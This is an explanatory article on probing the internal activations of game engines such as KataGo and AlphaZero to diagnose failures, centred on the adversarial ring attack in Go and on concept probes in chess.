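# Probing game engines' internal representations to diagnose their failures

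## How game engines work and the two ways they can fail

Game engines are programs that play board games such as chess and Go. Many of the strongest now combine a neural network, which learned the game by playing against itself, with a search that tries out future moves and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. These engines beat every human in ordinary play, but they occasionally make mistakes that an amateur would avoid. Researchers use probing to look for the cause of such a mistake inside the network. They check whether they can read a fact about the position, such as how close a group of stones is to capture, from the numbers the network computes.

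*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a good example. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine, played Black against a program that the researchers had trained to find its weaknesses. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. From move 74, White slowly surrounded a large ring of black stones at the top left. Up to move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move that a person with a few months' experience might find. KataGo played elsewhere, White closed the trap, and the remaining 109 moves did not change the result. In games like this one, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture.

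The network may never have computed that the ring was in danger, or it may have done so and a later step in the computation overrode the result. Telling these two failures apart requires a little knowledge of Go and a rough idea of how the engine works.

### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, which is 19 by 19 in the standard game. Stones never move once they are placed. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, so losing a large group usually decides the game.

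Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the grid form a group, and each empty point next to a group is one of its liberties. When White fills the last liberty of a black group, the whole group comes off the board. Three black stones in an L shape in the middle of an otherwise empty board have seven liberties. Adding up the empty neighbours stone by stone gives eight, because the point in the crook of the L touches two of the stones and is counted twice.

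An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. White normally cannot play in a Black group's eye, because the new stone would have no liberties. White can play there only to capture the group, which requires the eye to be its last liberty. A group with two separate eyes is therefore permanently safe, because White would have to fill both and cannot fill either one first. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if its owner cannot prevent its capture. Many groups have no eyes but a fair number of liberties. They may have to win a race against the enemy stones around them, in which the side that fills the other's liberties first makes the capture. A single liberty can decide the race, so counting liberties matters.

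### Self-play training

KataGo follows the approach of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network that takes in a position and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result. The policy head produces the probabilities and the value head produces the estimate, and both heads sit on top of the same stack of layers.

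The search grows a tree of possible futures from the current position. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, which he created. The search walks down the tree again and again, and at each step it takes the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √(total N) / (1 + N)

Here V is the average estimate for the positions already explored beyond that move, P is the policy head's probability for it, N is the number of earlier walks through it, and total N is the sum of N over all the alternatives. At the end of each walk, the search adds a new position to the tree and the network evaluates it. Early on, the rule favours moves that the policy head rates highly. As the walks accumulate, V counts for more, and the search explores moves that turned out badly less often. The number of visits is the number of positions the search evaluates before the engine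 moves. With one visit there is no search, and the move comes straight from the policy head. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and far above the best humans with 4,096 visits.

Training data comes from games in which the engine plays both sides. For each recorded turn the search yields π, the share of visits that went to each move, and at the end the game yields a result z. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

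(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term trains the value head to predict the result of the game, the logarithmic term trains the policy head to predict the search's choice of moves, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. KataGo scores the value head a little differently, on the probabilities of a win and a loss. Because the network plays better with search than alone, it is always learning to predict a player stronger than itself, and each improvement in the network also improves the search. KataGo's main run in 2019 repeated this loop for 19 days and 4.2 million games.

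Enthusiasts have built other engines in a similar way, including Leela Chess Zero. The same method works for different games, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that learned chess cannot play Go well.

The training formula has no terms for liberties, eyes or rings. A network learns whatever internal quantities help it predict moves and results in the positions that self-play happens to produce. The result of a game also provides little information, because it is a single noisy outcome for the whole game. Wu therefore gave KataGo an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end, so that a misjudged corner produces a correction for that corner. This speeds up learning, but it cannot help much with shapes that rarely occur.

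### Layers, activations and convolution

KataGo's network takes in a position as 18 board-sized grids of zeros and ones. Some mark where the stones are. Three mark stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties, which hand-written code works out beforehand. Groups with four or more liberties get no such label, so the network can only get their exact count by computing it.

Each layer turns one stack of grids into another. In the largest network of the 2019 run, a layer had 256 grids, or 92,416 numbers for every position on a full 19×19 board. These numbers are the layer's activations, which researchers examine when looking for a concept inside the engine.

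Most of the layers are 3×3 convolutions. Each one computes the new number at a point by multiplying the old numbers at that point and its eight neighbours by learned weights and adding them up, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Points farther away have no effect within that layer, so information needs about ten layers to reach a spot ten points away. Silver and colleagues thought this made Go a natural fit for such networks, because the rules also define liberties by adjacency. That seems right for a small group, but no single layer covers the whole of a long, winding one, so the liberty count has to build up piece by piece along the stones.

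KataGo also shares information across the whole board, using what Wu calls global pooling. At two or three places in the stack, it takes averages and maxima of some grids over the board and feeds them back to every point. This helps it determine who is ahead, or whether something in the far corner matters here. But an average over the board doesn't preserve where things are, so pooling alone doesn't supply the liberties of a particular group.

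### Three kinds of failure

In one invented position, Black has a ring of stones with five liberties and no eyes. The ring encloses a living white group, and a white group with seven liberties surrounds it from outside. Black can save the ring only by playing at point A, one of its liberties, which would connect it to a safe black group. It is Black's turn, but the engine, playing Black, plays elsewhere. White can then take A, which leaves the ring with four liberties against seven, so Black loses the race.

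One possible cause is a capability limit, where the network has not computed what the right answer needs. In this case, no layer represents the ring's liberty count. The network detects individual stones and empty points but never combines them along the ring, maybe because it has too few layers or because training didn't reward doing so. The two heads then depend on a cruder rule, for instance that big groups near the centre usually survive.

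In misdirected computation, the network computes what it needs for the right answer, but later computation leads to a wrong output. A middle layer holds the count of five, and perhaps even the fact that the ring will lose the race. Later layers combine this with Black's enormous lead, which nearly always accompanied an easy win in self-play, and the network outputs a 99% win estimate and a quiet move on the other side of the board.

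A faulty algorithm is a learned computation that is right on common positions and wrong on a rare kind. Suppose that at every stone the network takes a running total of liberties from the neighbouring stones, adds the liberties next to that stone, and passes the sum along. This can give the right answer for a group that branches but never closes. In a ring, the totals return to where they started, and the network counts the same liberties again. It could then count a ring's five liberties as ten and decide that the ring can wait because the opposing group has only seven, which would be correct if the ring really had ten.

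Wu proposed roughly this account of KataGo's blunders in comments on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, and was more than 70% confident that it is qualitatively right. He guessed that large rings that are not already safe for another reason appear in fewer than 0.1% of games, too rarely for training to favour a correct method that demands more of the network. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he suggests another possible explanation. Players judge whether an eye is real, or one that the opponent can eventually force them to fill, largely by who holds the four points diagonal to it. This rule of thumb works for ordinary groups but fails for a group that loops round on itself.

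Double-counting may not fully explain the ring attack, even though it fits the step-by-step nature of convolution. The attack also works against an engine, described on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, that is built on a vision transformer, a kind of network in which any part of the board can affect any other within one layer.

Strictly speaking, a faulty algorithm is a capability limit on the positions where it goes wrong, since the network does not contain the true count. The basic division is still between facts the network lacks and facts it has but does not use. The faulty algorithm has its own name because it leads to a more specific prediction, that the network should contain a definite wrong count that is too high on rings and correct on similar groups that do not close.

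### Why the difference matters, and why moves cannot settle it

If the liberty count is missing from the network, it has to be added through more layers, more training, or an extra input like the one KataGo already has for groups with up to three liberties. If the network has the count but the count has no effect, a bigger network might not help, and it makes more sense to change how the later layers use it. A faulty algorithm calls for training on positions where its shortcut fails, with enough of them that a better method would improve the network's results in training.

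KataGo's developers have tried adding such positions. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the issue is "still unsolved" at a fundamental level. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new attacker that used a bigger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games against the KataGo network of May 2024, at 65,536 visits per move. Perhaps the network learned a longer list of special cases instead of a general way to count. But it would also lose in this way if it counted every ring correctly and didn't use the count for unfamiliar shapes.

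The engine's moves are weak evidence here because all three failures lead to the same move in the invented position. An engine also plays elsewhere when it correctly evaluates itself as ahead. The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares KataGo's play while its ring is under attack to the small, slack moves AlphaGo made in games it was winning comfortably.

Correct moves can also be misleading, because an engine may make them for reasons unrelated to the threat. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that their attacker lost. In six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but mostly with moves that would also make sense for a player tidying up a won game. An early version of KataGo resisted one form of the attack better than later versions, apparently because it made more defensive moves of every kind when it was far ahead.

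Search makes failures even harder to diagnose. The same researchers picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win and missed it with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them. But a search that long can find the capture by playing it out, regardless of how the network first evaluated the position. Turning search off removes that complication but leaves only the outputs of the two heads. These show that the danger did not affect the answer, but not whether an earlier layer had encoded it.

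That leaves the activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts there with probes, small models that predict a concept from a network's activations, and they warn that the method finds correlations and does not show causes. A diagnosis therefore needs more than a successful probe:

1. Choose a failure that is repeatable and that turns on a fact one can state exactly, such as a liberty count.
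2. Train a probe to predict that fact from the activations.
3. Check that the probe's success reflects the network's computation, and not the probe's own learning or some easier clue in the position.
4. Change the activations and see whether the engine's output changes with them.
5. Decide which kind of failure the evidence supports, if it supports one.

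## Choosing a failure to diagnose: ring-shaped groups in Go

Most kinds of mistakes that strong Go engines make would be poor subjects for probing. A probe needs many examples, so the failure has to happen reliably. Researchers also need to know the right answer without relying on the engine, because an odd-looking move by a superhuman player is often a good one. The failure should appear when the engine plays without search. If it appears only during a short search, the network may be fine and the search too short. Ideally, changing a stone or two switches the failure on or off, so that researchers can compare the network's activations on two nearly identical boards.

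The attack on KataGo's ring-shaped groups meets these conditions unusually well.

### How the attacker traps KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their attacker much as KataGo's developers trained KataGo, except that its opponent was always a fixed copy of KataGo and it learned only from its own moves. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies. It started from a random network and faced increasingly strong opponents, from early KataGo networks without search to the strongest network at up to 131,072 visits. The training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

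The attacker's opening moves are poor by normal standards. In the game from the previous section, it started a small group in one quarter of the board at move 20, in a spot where the group looked dead. KataGo surrounded the group. Elsewhere the attacker played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The researchers suspect that this helps the attacker later, because KataGo often doesn't answer moves where it is already strong. KataGo's stones around the small group had formed a ring, and the attacker then closed in around the ring until it could no longer escape.

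KataGo's win estimate can collapse and recover more than once before the capture. *Game analysis*, a page on the researchers' website, follows a game in which KataGo had 4,096 visits. Its estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250 and over 99% at move 254. It fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and collapsed for good at move 272, one move before the capture. The players were fighting a ko, a shape in which they could take single stones back from each other forever if the rules didn't make them play elsewhere before each recapture. Perhaps the search found the capture on some turns but missed it on others, when the ko exchanges pushed it further into the future.

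### What search does and does not fix

The attacker used 600 visits per move in all the matches below. In some of them, KataGo had a patch that stopped it from passing early, which the researchers had added to block a different attack.

| KataGo's visits per move | Patched? | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | No | 1,000 | 100% |
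| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Without search, KataGo lost every game, so the failure is clearly in the network. More search helps, but slowly. With ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games (72%). With so few games, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the drop from 97% is too large for that. All these figures are for the strongest network from before KataGo's developers began retraining it against the attack, and a diagnosis has to specify which network it concerns.

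Win rates combine several effects, though. An engine that searches more may judge rings better, but it may also form fewer of them or reply in ways the attacker predicts less accurately. Wang and colleagues therefore also varied the search on fixed positions, the ten last chances mentioned earlier. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

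Those positions came from games against a less trained attacker. The fully trained one sets longer traps. In games it won against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers also picked five games this attacker had won against KataGo with a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits at its last chance in each. It chose a losing move in all five.

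The way search works probably explains this. If the network rates the ring as safe in every position before the capture, then every line of play that stops short of the capture looks fine. Each extra move before the capture also multiplies the number of lines to search. Search can therefore compensate for the network's error when the capture is near, but it doesn't correct the error itself, so one visit is the natural setting for a diagnosis.

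### Why the right answer is not in doubt

The attacker that beats KataGo is otherwise a weak player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 points as White. In more than 2,300 games against the public on the online server KGS, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. KataGo would beat the people who beat the attacker, so its losses must come from a specific weakness that the attacker exploits. An experienced player can go through the game records and identify when the ring was still safe, which move would have saved it, and when it was lost.

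People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. The website's *Human games* page includes a game in which he beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. He even won after giving that bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The failure therefore doesn't depend on an exact, memorised sequence of moves, and researchers can produce new examples on purpose.

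A single game can supply quite a few positions with a lost ring. In one of Pelrine's games on KGS, the bot's ring could no longer be saved at move 189, although it still had several liberties, and he captured it at move 237. The ring is certainly lost in every position in between. Neighbouring positions from one game are very similar, however, so fifty of them are less useful for training a probe than fifty positions from different games.

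The attack also works against other engines, but the trained attacker wins much less often. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which had up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. The researchers expected both engines to be superhuman at these settings, yet both lost games to a program of beginner strength. The attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies, which put it at a disadvantage whenever its opponent played differently. Pelrine, who did not have this handicap, beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. According to *Vision transformer*, another page on the website, cyclic attacks also beat the engines Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. This suggests that a shared property is a more likely cause than a separate flaw in each engine. A diagnosis of KataGo might therefore apply to other engines, although each network would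 still need its own test.

### Switching the ring on and off

Removing one stone from a ring leaves a single C-shaped group, because the stones on either side of the gap are still connected through the rest of the ring. If an enemy stone replaces the removed stone, and the removed stone had no empty points next to it, the group also keeps the same number of liberties. This makes it possible to break a ring without changing much else.

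Wang and colleagues used this to construct minimal pairs, in which two positions differ by only one or two stones. They built one pair by hand from a simple position with few moves left to play. Changing the colours of two adjacent stones closes or breaks the ring but does not change the score, the liberty counts, the best moves, or which groups are alive or dead. Another pair comes from a game between one of the researchers and KataGo. Changing the colour of a single stone in that position shifts the score by at most one point and does not affect who is winning.

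In both of these pairs, the ring is dead and KataGo has lost whether or not the ring is complete, so a correct evaluation would hardly change between the two versions. Yet many KataGo networks evaluate them very differently. The researchers call the difference dramatic but don't quantify it.

This is good evidence that the ring shape matters. The group is about the same size in both versions and has the same liberties, and the rest of the board is the same, so none of these can explain the change by itself. However, the pairs don't show which of the three kinds of failure is occurring.

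The researchers based a third pair of positions on a game between KataGo and the attacker in which the ring is alive and KataGo is winning. The two positions differ only in the placement of one stone, which is moved by a single space. In one, the ring is complete, and in the other, it has a gap that KataGo could still fill. Calling the group safe is correct in both. With the dead rings, an activation that differs between positions could reflect either the ring or the error that comes with it. If the same activation also differs when the ring is alive, it more likely reflects the ring.

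A ring with a gap may still trigger part of the failure, though. KataGo has also misjudged a ring with one stone missing, and the researchers think its network probably already treats such a group as a ring.

Any change to the board changes some activations, even if it has nothing to do with rings, so the researchers made a control pair from the same game. In both versions, the ring is already broken elsewhere, and moving the most recent stone neither closes it nor affects the game. An activation that differed just as much in this pair would be responding to the moved stone. The activations that had stood out in the other pairs did not stand out here.

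Three pairs and a control are enough to show that the effect exists, but too few to train a probe. They also keep the liberty count fixed, and a probe for liberties must be trained on positions where the count varies. Wu made such positions for KataGo's retraining. He spent several hours adding versions of the same ring-shaped groups with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of eyes that look false but are real. With both sets of positions, researchers can vary the ring and the liberty count separately and check which one affects the network's output.

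### Failures that are harder to diagnose

The patch in the table above was a response to the pass attack, which the researchers had found first. In Go, a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. The attacker secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and leaves some weak stones in KataGo's area. When KataGo passes, the attacker passes too and wins on points. *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the attacker wins because the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, give KataGo no points for an area that still contains those stones. The version of the rules used in these games removes stones automatically only if they could not survive even if KataGo passed on every turn. Two people would normally agree that the weak stones were dead, remove them, and declare KataGo the winner.

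This failure is repeatable. In 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its value head always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning, and on average it predicted a lead of 134.5 points when it was about to lose by 86.

Some people objected that KataGo was only playing by human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the rules they used and received them as an input, and that they had turned off its options for human-style passing. The error is therefore real, but according to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, the plain and modified versions of these rules lead to different play only in decisions about passing. The right answer depends on a scoring convention, and KataGo's confidence would be reasonable under the human one. Researchers would have to choose a scoring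 convention before they could build a probe for "who is winning".

The pass attack also mostly fails when KataGo searches even a little. The attacker's win rate fell from 100% to about 15% when KataGo had 8 visits. A version of the attacker that simulated KataGo's search did better at 8 visits, but won only 8% of its games at 16. The attacker lost all 1,600 test games against the patched KataGo.

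Partway through training, before it settled on rings, the ring attacker exploited another weakness. It won by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, amid many kos and single stones that KataGo could have taken. This worked consistently against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits, because the capture usually came immediately after the mistake. Most of the targeted groups were not rings. These positions involve liberties, but they also contain so many other features that it would be hard to find one to switch on and off.

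Complicated openings have a different problem, which is that a probe would have no obvious concept to look for. Some lines of the Flying Dagger opening require unusual moves to avoid a disadvantage, and engines can get them wrong. KataGo's developers responded by adding a large collection of variations to its training. Finding the right move takes long analysis, and no single fact, like a liberty count, explains why it is right.

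Even a position that is easy for people can be a poor choice. The researchers built one in which Black wins by connecting its separate groups and answering each White threat to cut them apart. When KataGo plays itself from this position, Black loses 40% of the time. But Black has to respond correctly for many moves in a row, so the mistake can happen at any of them.

Ladders look more promising, though they are a better subject in an engine whose network has to work them out than in KataGo. A ladder is a chase across the board in which, each turn, the defender has only one move to try to escape and the attacker has only one move to continue. Whether it ends in capture can depend on stones on the far side of the board, so minimal pairs should be easy to make. In KataGo, hand-written code works out ladders and gives the result to the network as an input, so a successful probe might only be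 recovering that input.

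## Training a concept probe: the AlphaZero chess study

McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero is a good worked example of how to train a probe on a game engine. They wanted to know how much human chess knowledge the network had learned from self-play. Programmers had already turned much of human chess theory into code, so the researchers could test the network for about two hundred concepts with a single procedure. Explaining a blunder requires some changes to their method, but most of the steps are the same.

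### Turning a concept into a number

A concept here is a function that takes a position and returns a number. One of the simplest returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others return a finely graded score or a count, such as how many more pawns one side has.

The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function. The function adds up separate scores for features such as material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility (how many squares the pieces attack), king safety and threats. Each feature has a score for White, a score for Black and a total, which is White's score minus Black's. These scores come in middlegame and endgame versions, plus a version that mixes the two according to how far the game has gone. The researchers chose version 8 because other writers had already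 described at length how its judgement differs from AlphaZero's.

They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, most of them narrower, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once or whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. Another, "mate threat", is whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were the opponent's turn. A few concepts don't quite fit the definition. For instance, whether the next move in the game was a capture on a certain square depends on what the human player did as well as on the position.

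Some of these concepts are plain facts, but others include a judgement. Stockfish's threats score combines the threats on the board with its programmers' opinion of how much each is worth. If a probe predicts this score badly, the network may not represent the threats, or it may represent them but weigh them differently. A liberty count in Go doesn't have this ambiguity because it involves no weighting.

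### Collecting the positions

The researchers randomly picked 100,000 games from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. They computed each concept's value and AlphaZero's activations for every position and removed exact duplicates. For each graded concept, they then drew 100,000 positions to train the probe, 30,000 to choose its settings (the validation set) and 30,000 for the final test.

For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions. Otherwise, a probe for a concept present in 5% of positions could be right 95% of the time by always answering "no". Balancing the data left rare concepts with fewer usable positions, but the smallest training set still had 50,363.

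The probes used human games, so the test positions stayed the same for every version of the network, whereas self-play games would have changed as the engine improved. But a random sample of games is little help in studying a rare failure. If large, unsettled rings are as rare in Go as Wu suspects, a sample of ordinary games would contain almost none, and researchers would have to find or construct such positions deliberately.

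The 160,000 positions for a graded chess concept average fewer than two per game, so the probe is rarely tested on a position only a move away from one it trained on. If researchers take dozens of ring positions from a single game, they should put them all in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe could score well by recognising the game.

### Fitting the probe

AlphaZero's chess network has 20 blocks, and the researchers count each block as one layer. A block applies two convolutions and adds the result to the activations it received, so information can pass through a block nearly unchanged. Each block outputs 256 grids the size of the chessboard, or 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. The researchers recorded all activations without running AlphaZero's search.

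For a graded concept, the probe is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

The z's are the activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe puts this sum through the logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A result above 0.5 counts as a yes.

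Training looks for the weights and constant that make this quantity as small as possible:

average of (prediction − true value)² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄| + |b|)

The network's own parameters stay fixed throughout. The first term is the probe's average squared error on the training positions. The second is an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights. With 16,384 weights and only 100,000 positions, a probe without a penalty could fit many chance patterns in the training data. The L1 penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, because a weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the average error by more than λ times its absolute value. If λ is 0.01, for example, a weight of 2 has to reduce the error by more than 0.02. The researchers tried λ values of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for graded concepts and 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no concepts, and used the validation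 set to choose between them.

The probe is deliberately linear, so it can only compute a weighted sum of the layer's activations. A more powerful probe could extract the locations of the pieces from the activations and compute the concept itself, which would reveal little about the network.

However, the penalty can make a probe miss information that the network represents. The researchers illustrate this with a hypothetical grid in the network that is zero everywhere except at the opposing queen's square, where it is positive if the queen can be captured. The grid contains all the information a probe needs, but that information is spread over 64 activations, one for each square. Queens are capturable on some squares much more often than on others, so with a large enough penalty, the probe keeps weights only for the common squares and misses captures elsewhere.

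This problem would probably be worse in Go, where the board has 361 points and a ring can appear almost anywhere. One remedy would be a probe that uses the same weights at every point.

### Scoring the probe

For graded concepts, the score is the coefficient of determination, r², on the test positions:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average true value)

In an invented example with four test positions, the penalty has left a mobility probe with only two nonzero weights, 2 for activation A and −1 for activation B, and a constant of 0.5. In the first position, A is 1 and B is 0.5, so the prediction is 2 × 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

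| Position | A | B | Prediction | True value | Squared error | Squared distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The average true value is 1. The squared errors add up to 2 and the true values' squared distances from the average add up to 10, so r² = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. A perfect probe would score 1, and a probe that ignored the activations and always predicted the average would score 0. On new positions, a probe can score below 0 if it does worse than always predicting the average.

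For yes-or-no concepts, the score is 2 × (share of correct answers) − 1. Half the answers are yes, so guessing scores about 0. A probe that is right in 900 of 1,000 positions scores 0.8.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that there is no score above which a concept is definitely present. An r² of 0.5 could mean that the network has a rough version of the concept, an exact version that the penalty makes hard to read, or something else that often accompanies the concept. They therefore rely mainly on comparing scores.

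### What the network had learned, and where

The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer, and repeated this for many versions of the network saved during its training. The network trained for a million steps, each of which updated its parameters using a batch of 4,096 positions. For each concept, the researchers plotted the probe's score against layer and training step as a surface, with greater height meaning a better score. Two edges of the surface serve as baselines, because at layer 0 the probe gets the raw input, and at step 0 the network's parameters are still random.

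The probes eventually predicted Stockfish's total score surprisingly well, given that AlphaZero had never encountered Stockfish's evaluation. They did badly for the first 16,000 steps, but from 64,000 steps onwards r² was above 0.75 after about ten layers, which means the probe's squared error was less than a quarter of what it would be if it always guessed the average. This doesn't mean that AlphaZero evaluates positions in the same way as Stockfish, because any two good methods of judging who is winning will agree most of the time.

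For many concepts, the scores start to rise sharply at around 32,000 steps. AlphaZero's play was also changing quickly during this period. The network from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, and standard opening moves became popular between steps 25,000 and 60,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reviewed the games before seeing the other results. He thought the earlier version lost because its estimates of the pieces' values were crude. In the peer-reviewed version of 2022, McGrath and colleagues add that the scores typically climb through the early layers and level off after about the tenth. A second training run, starting from different random parameters, gave similar maps.

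The change from layer to layer is more useful for diagnosis. Probes for check and for captures of the queen improve steadily over the first few layers, as expected from convolutions. The network needs several layers to detect a bishop's move across the whole board, so early layers can only represent short-range captures. The researchers found more direct evidence of this by breaking the activations down into recurring patterns, without using labels. One pattern marked where pieces could move diagonally, and in the first layer it covered moves of at most three squares.

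Scores for mate threats keep rising through the network. To predict a mate threat, a probe needs information about what the opponent could do next, and all of these activations come from a network running without search. The researchers therefore conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, though in the 2022 version they are slightly more cautious and call this arguable.

In well-trained networks, scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance (which compares the mix of pieces on each side) instead peak at an early layer and drop a long way by the last. Later layers may have used the information and then discarded it, or they may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Either way, a researcher who tested only the last layer would wrongly conclude that the network had never computed the concept. The drop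 isn't a sign of misdirected computation, since it may be what normally happens to an intermediate result after use.

To connect the concepts with the network's output, the researchers also worked in the opposite direction and predicted the value head's estimate from the concepts:

predicted estimate = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The c's are the true values of the concepts, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of the value head. Material became important early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats gained most of their weight after 32,000 steps. When the researchers used only piece counts, the weights settled near the values beginners learn, such as three pawns for a knight and nine for a queen. Imbalance had almost no weight, which fits its absence from the last layer. The weights show which features the estimate tends to follow, but not whether the network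 computes its estimate from them.

### When a probe finds nothing

Some concepts never became decodable. Their scores were low at every layer and every stage of training, and a few stayed near zero. A disproportionate number of these concepts involved pawns. One example is the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as that player's only bishop.

The researchers suspect that this result comes from the penalty on the probe's weights rather than from AlphaZero failing to represent pawn-related concepts. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece, so a probe needs many small weights to track them, and the penalty discourages that.

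Piece counts show the problem more clearly. A probe can easily predict each side's material, counted in standard piece values, from the raw input. The difference between the two sides is also a linear function of the input, so a linear probe should in principle be able to predict it too. Yet the probes could do so only after the network had been trained, and they did better in deeper layers. The researchers infer that the penalty allowed the probe to use only part of the input, while the trained network stores the difference more compactly. The definition of r² may also contribute, because each side's material falls a lot over a game while the difference usually stays near zero, so a one-pawn error lowers r² much more for the difference.

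A low score therefore doesn't establish a capability limit. A researcher would at least want to try a weaker penalty and a different kind of probe before concluding that the network lacks the concept.

### Learning from the probe's largest errors

The study comes closest to diagnosis when it examines positions where a good probe made large errors. The researchers computed the squared error on every test position for the probe that predicts Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They then examined the largest 0.05% of errors, about 15 of the 30,000 positions. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

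Suppose that Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take Black's queen in return. Stockfish's evaluation counts the pieces on the board, so it scores White as a queen behind. This does no harm in a real game because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to allow for the recapture. The researchers hypothesized that the layer-10 activations already reflected the recapture, which Stockfish's evaluation leaves out. This would explain why the probe, which was trained to predict Stockfish's score from those activations, predicted too high a score in such positions.

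If they are right, the problem in these positions was with the concept, not the network. The same problem could affect any diagnosis that takes its "true" values from another program.

The errors could also come from the penalty, which shrinks the weights and so tends to pull extreme predictions towards the average. Few positions are as extreme as being a queen down. Human players often resign when they lose a queen for nothing, so many of the positions with such a large deficit may come from the middle of an exchange, whether or not the exchange causes the errors. However, the outliers had similar activations to one another, while many other clusters of positions with extreme scores contained no outliers, which is some evidence against this explanation. A stronger test would compare the probe's errors in positions where White is a queen down and can recapture with its errors in equally bad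 positions where White can't.

The researchers found this example in the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried, without adjusting the cutoff. But they expect that in many other cases a large error will only mean that the probe failed.

The same approach could work for the rings in Go. Researchers could train a liberty probe on ordinary groups, collect its worst errors, and check whether rings are overrepresented among them and whether the probe overestimates their liberties.

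McGrath and colleagues mapped what AlphaZero had learned about chess, but they did not collect its blunders, compare the activations behind good and bad moves, or ask whether a concept was missing when the engine went wrong. Other researchers can't easily do this, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or the network's parameters. Work on the causes of specific failures has to use openly available engines, such as Leela Chess Zero and KataGo.

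### Concepts that no one had named

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought to define. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to avoid this limit by using AlphaZero's search in place of human labels. In each position, they took AlphaZero's preferred line of play and some inferior lines from the same search. They then looked for a direction in the activations, again with mostly zero weights, along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. Such a direction might correspond to the reason for preferring that line. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they first tested the general method on known concepts. At layer 19, the directions ranked new examples correctly about 76% of the time for Stockfish's concepts and 99% of the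 time for the presence of particular pieces.

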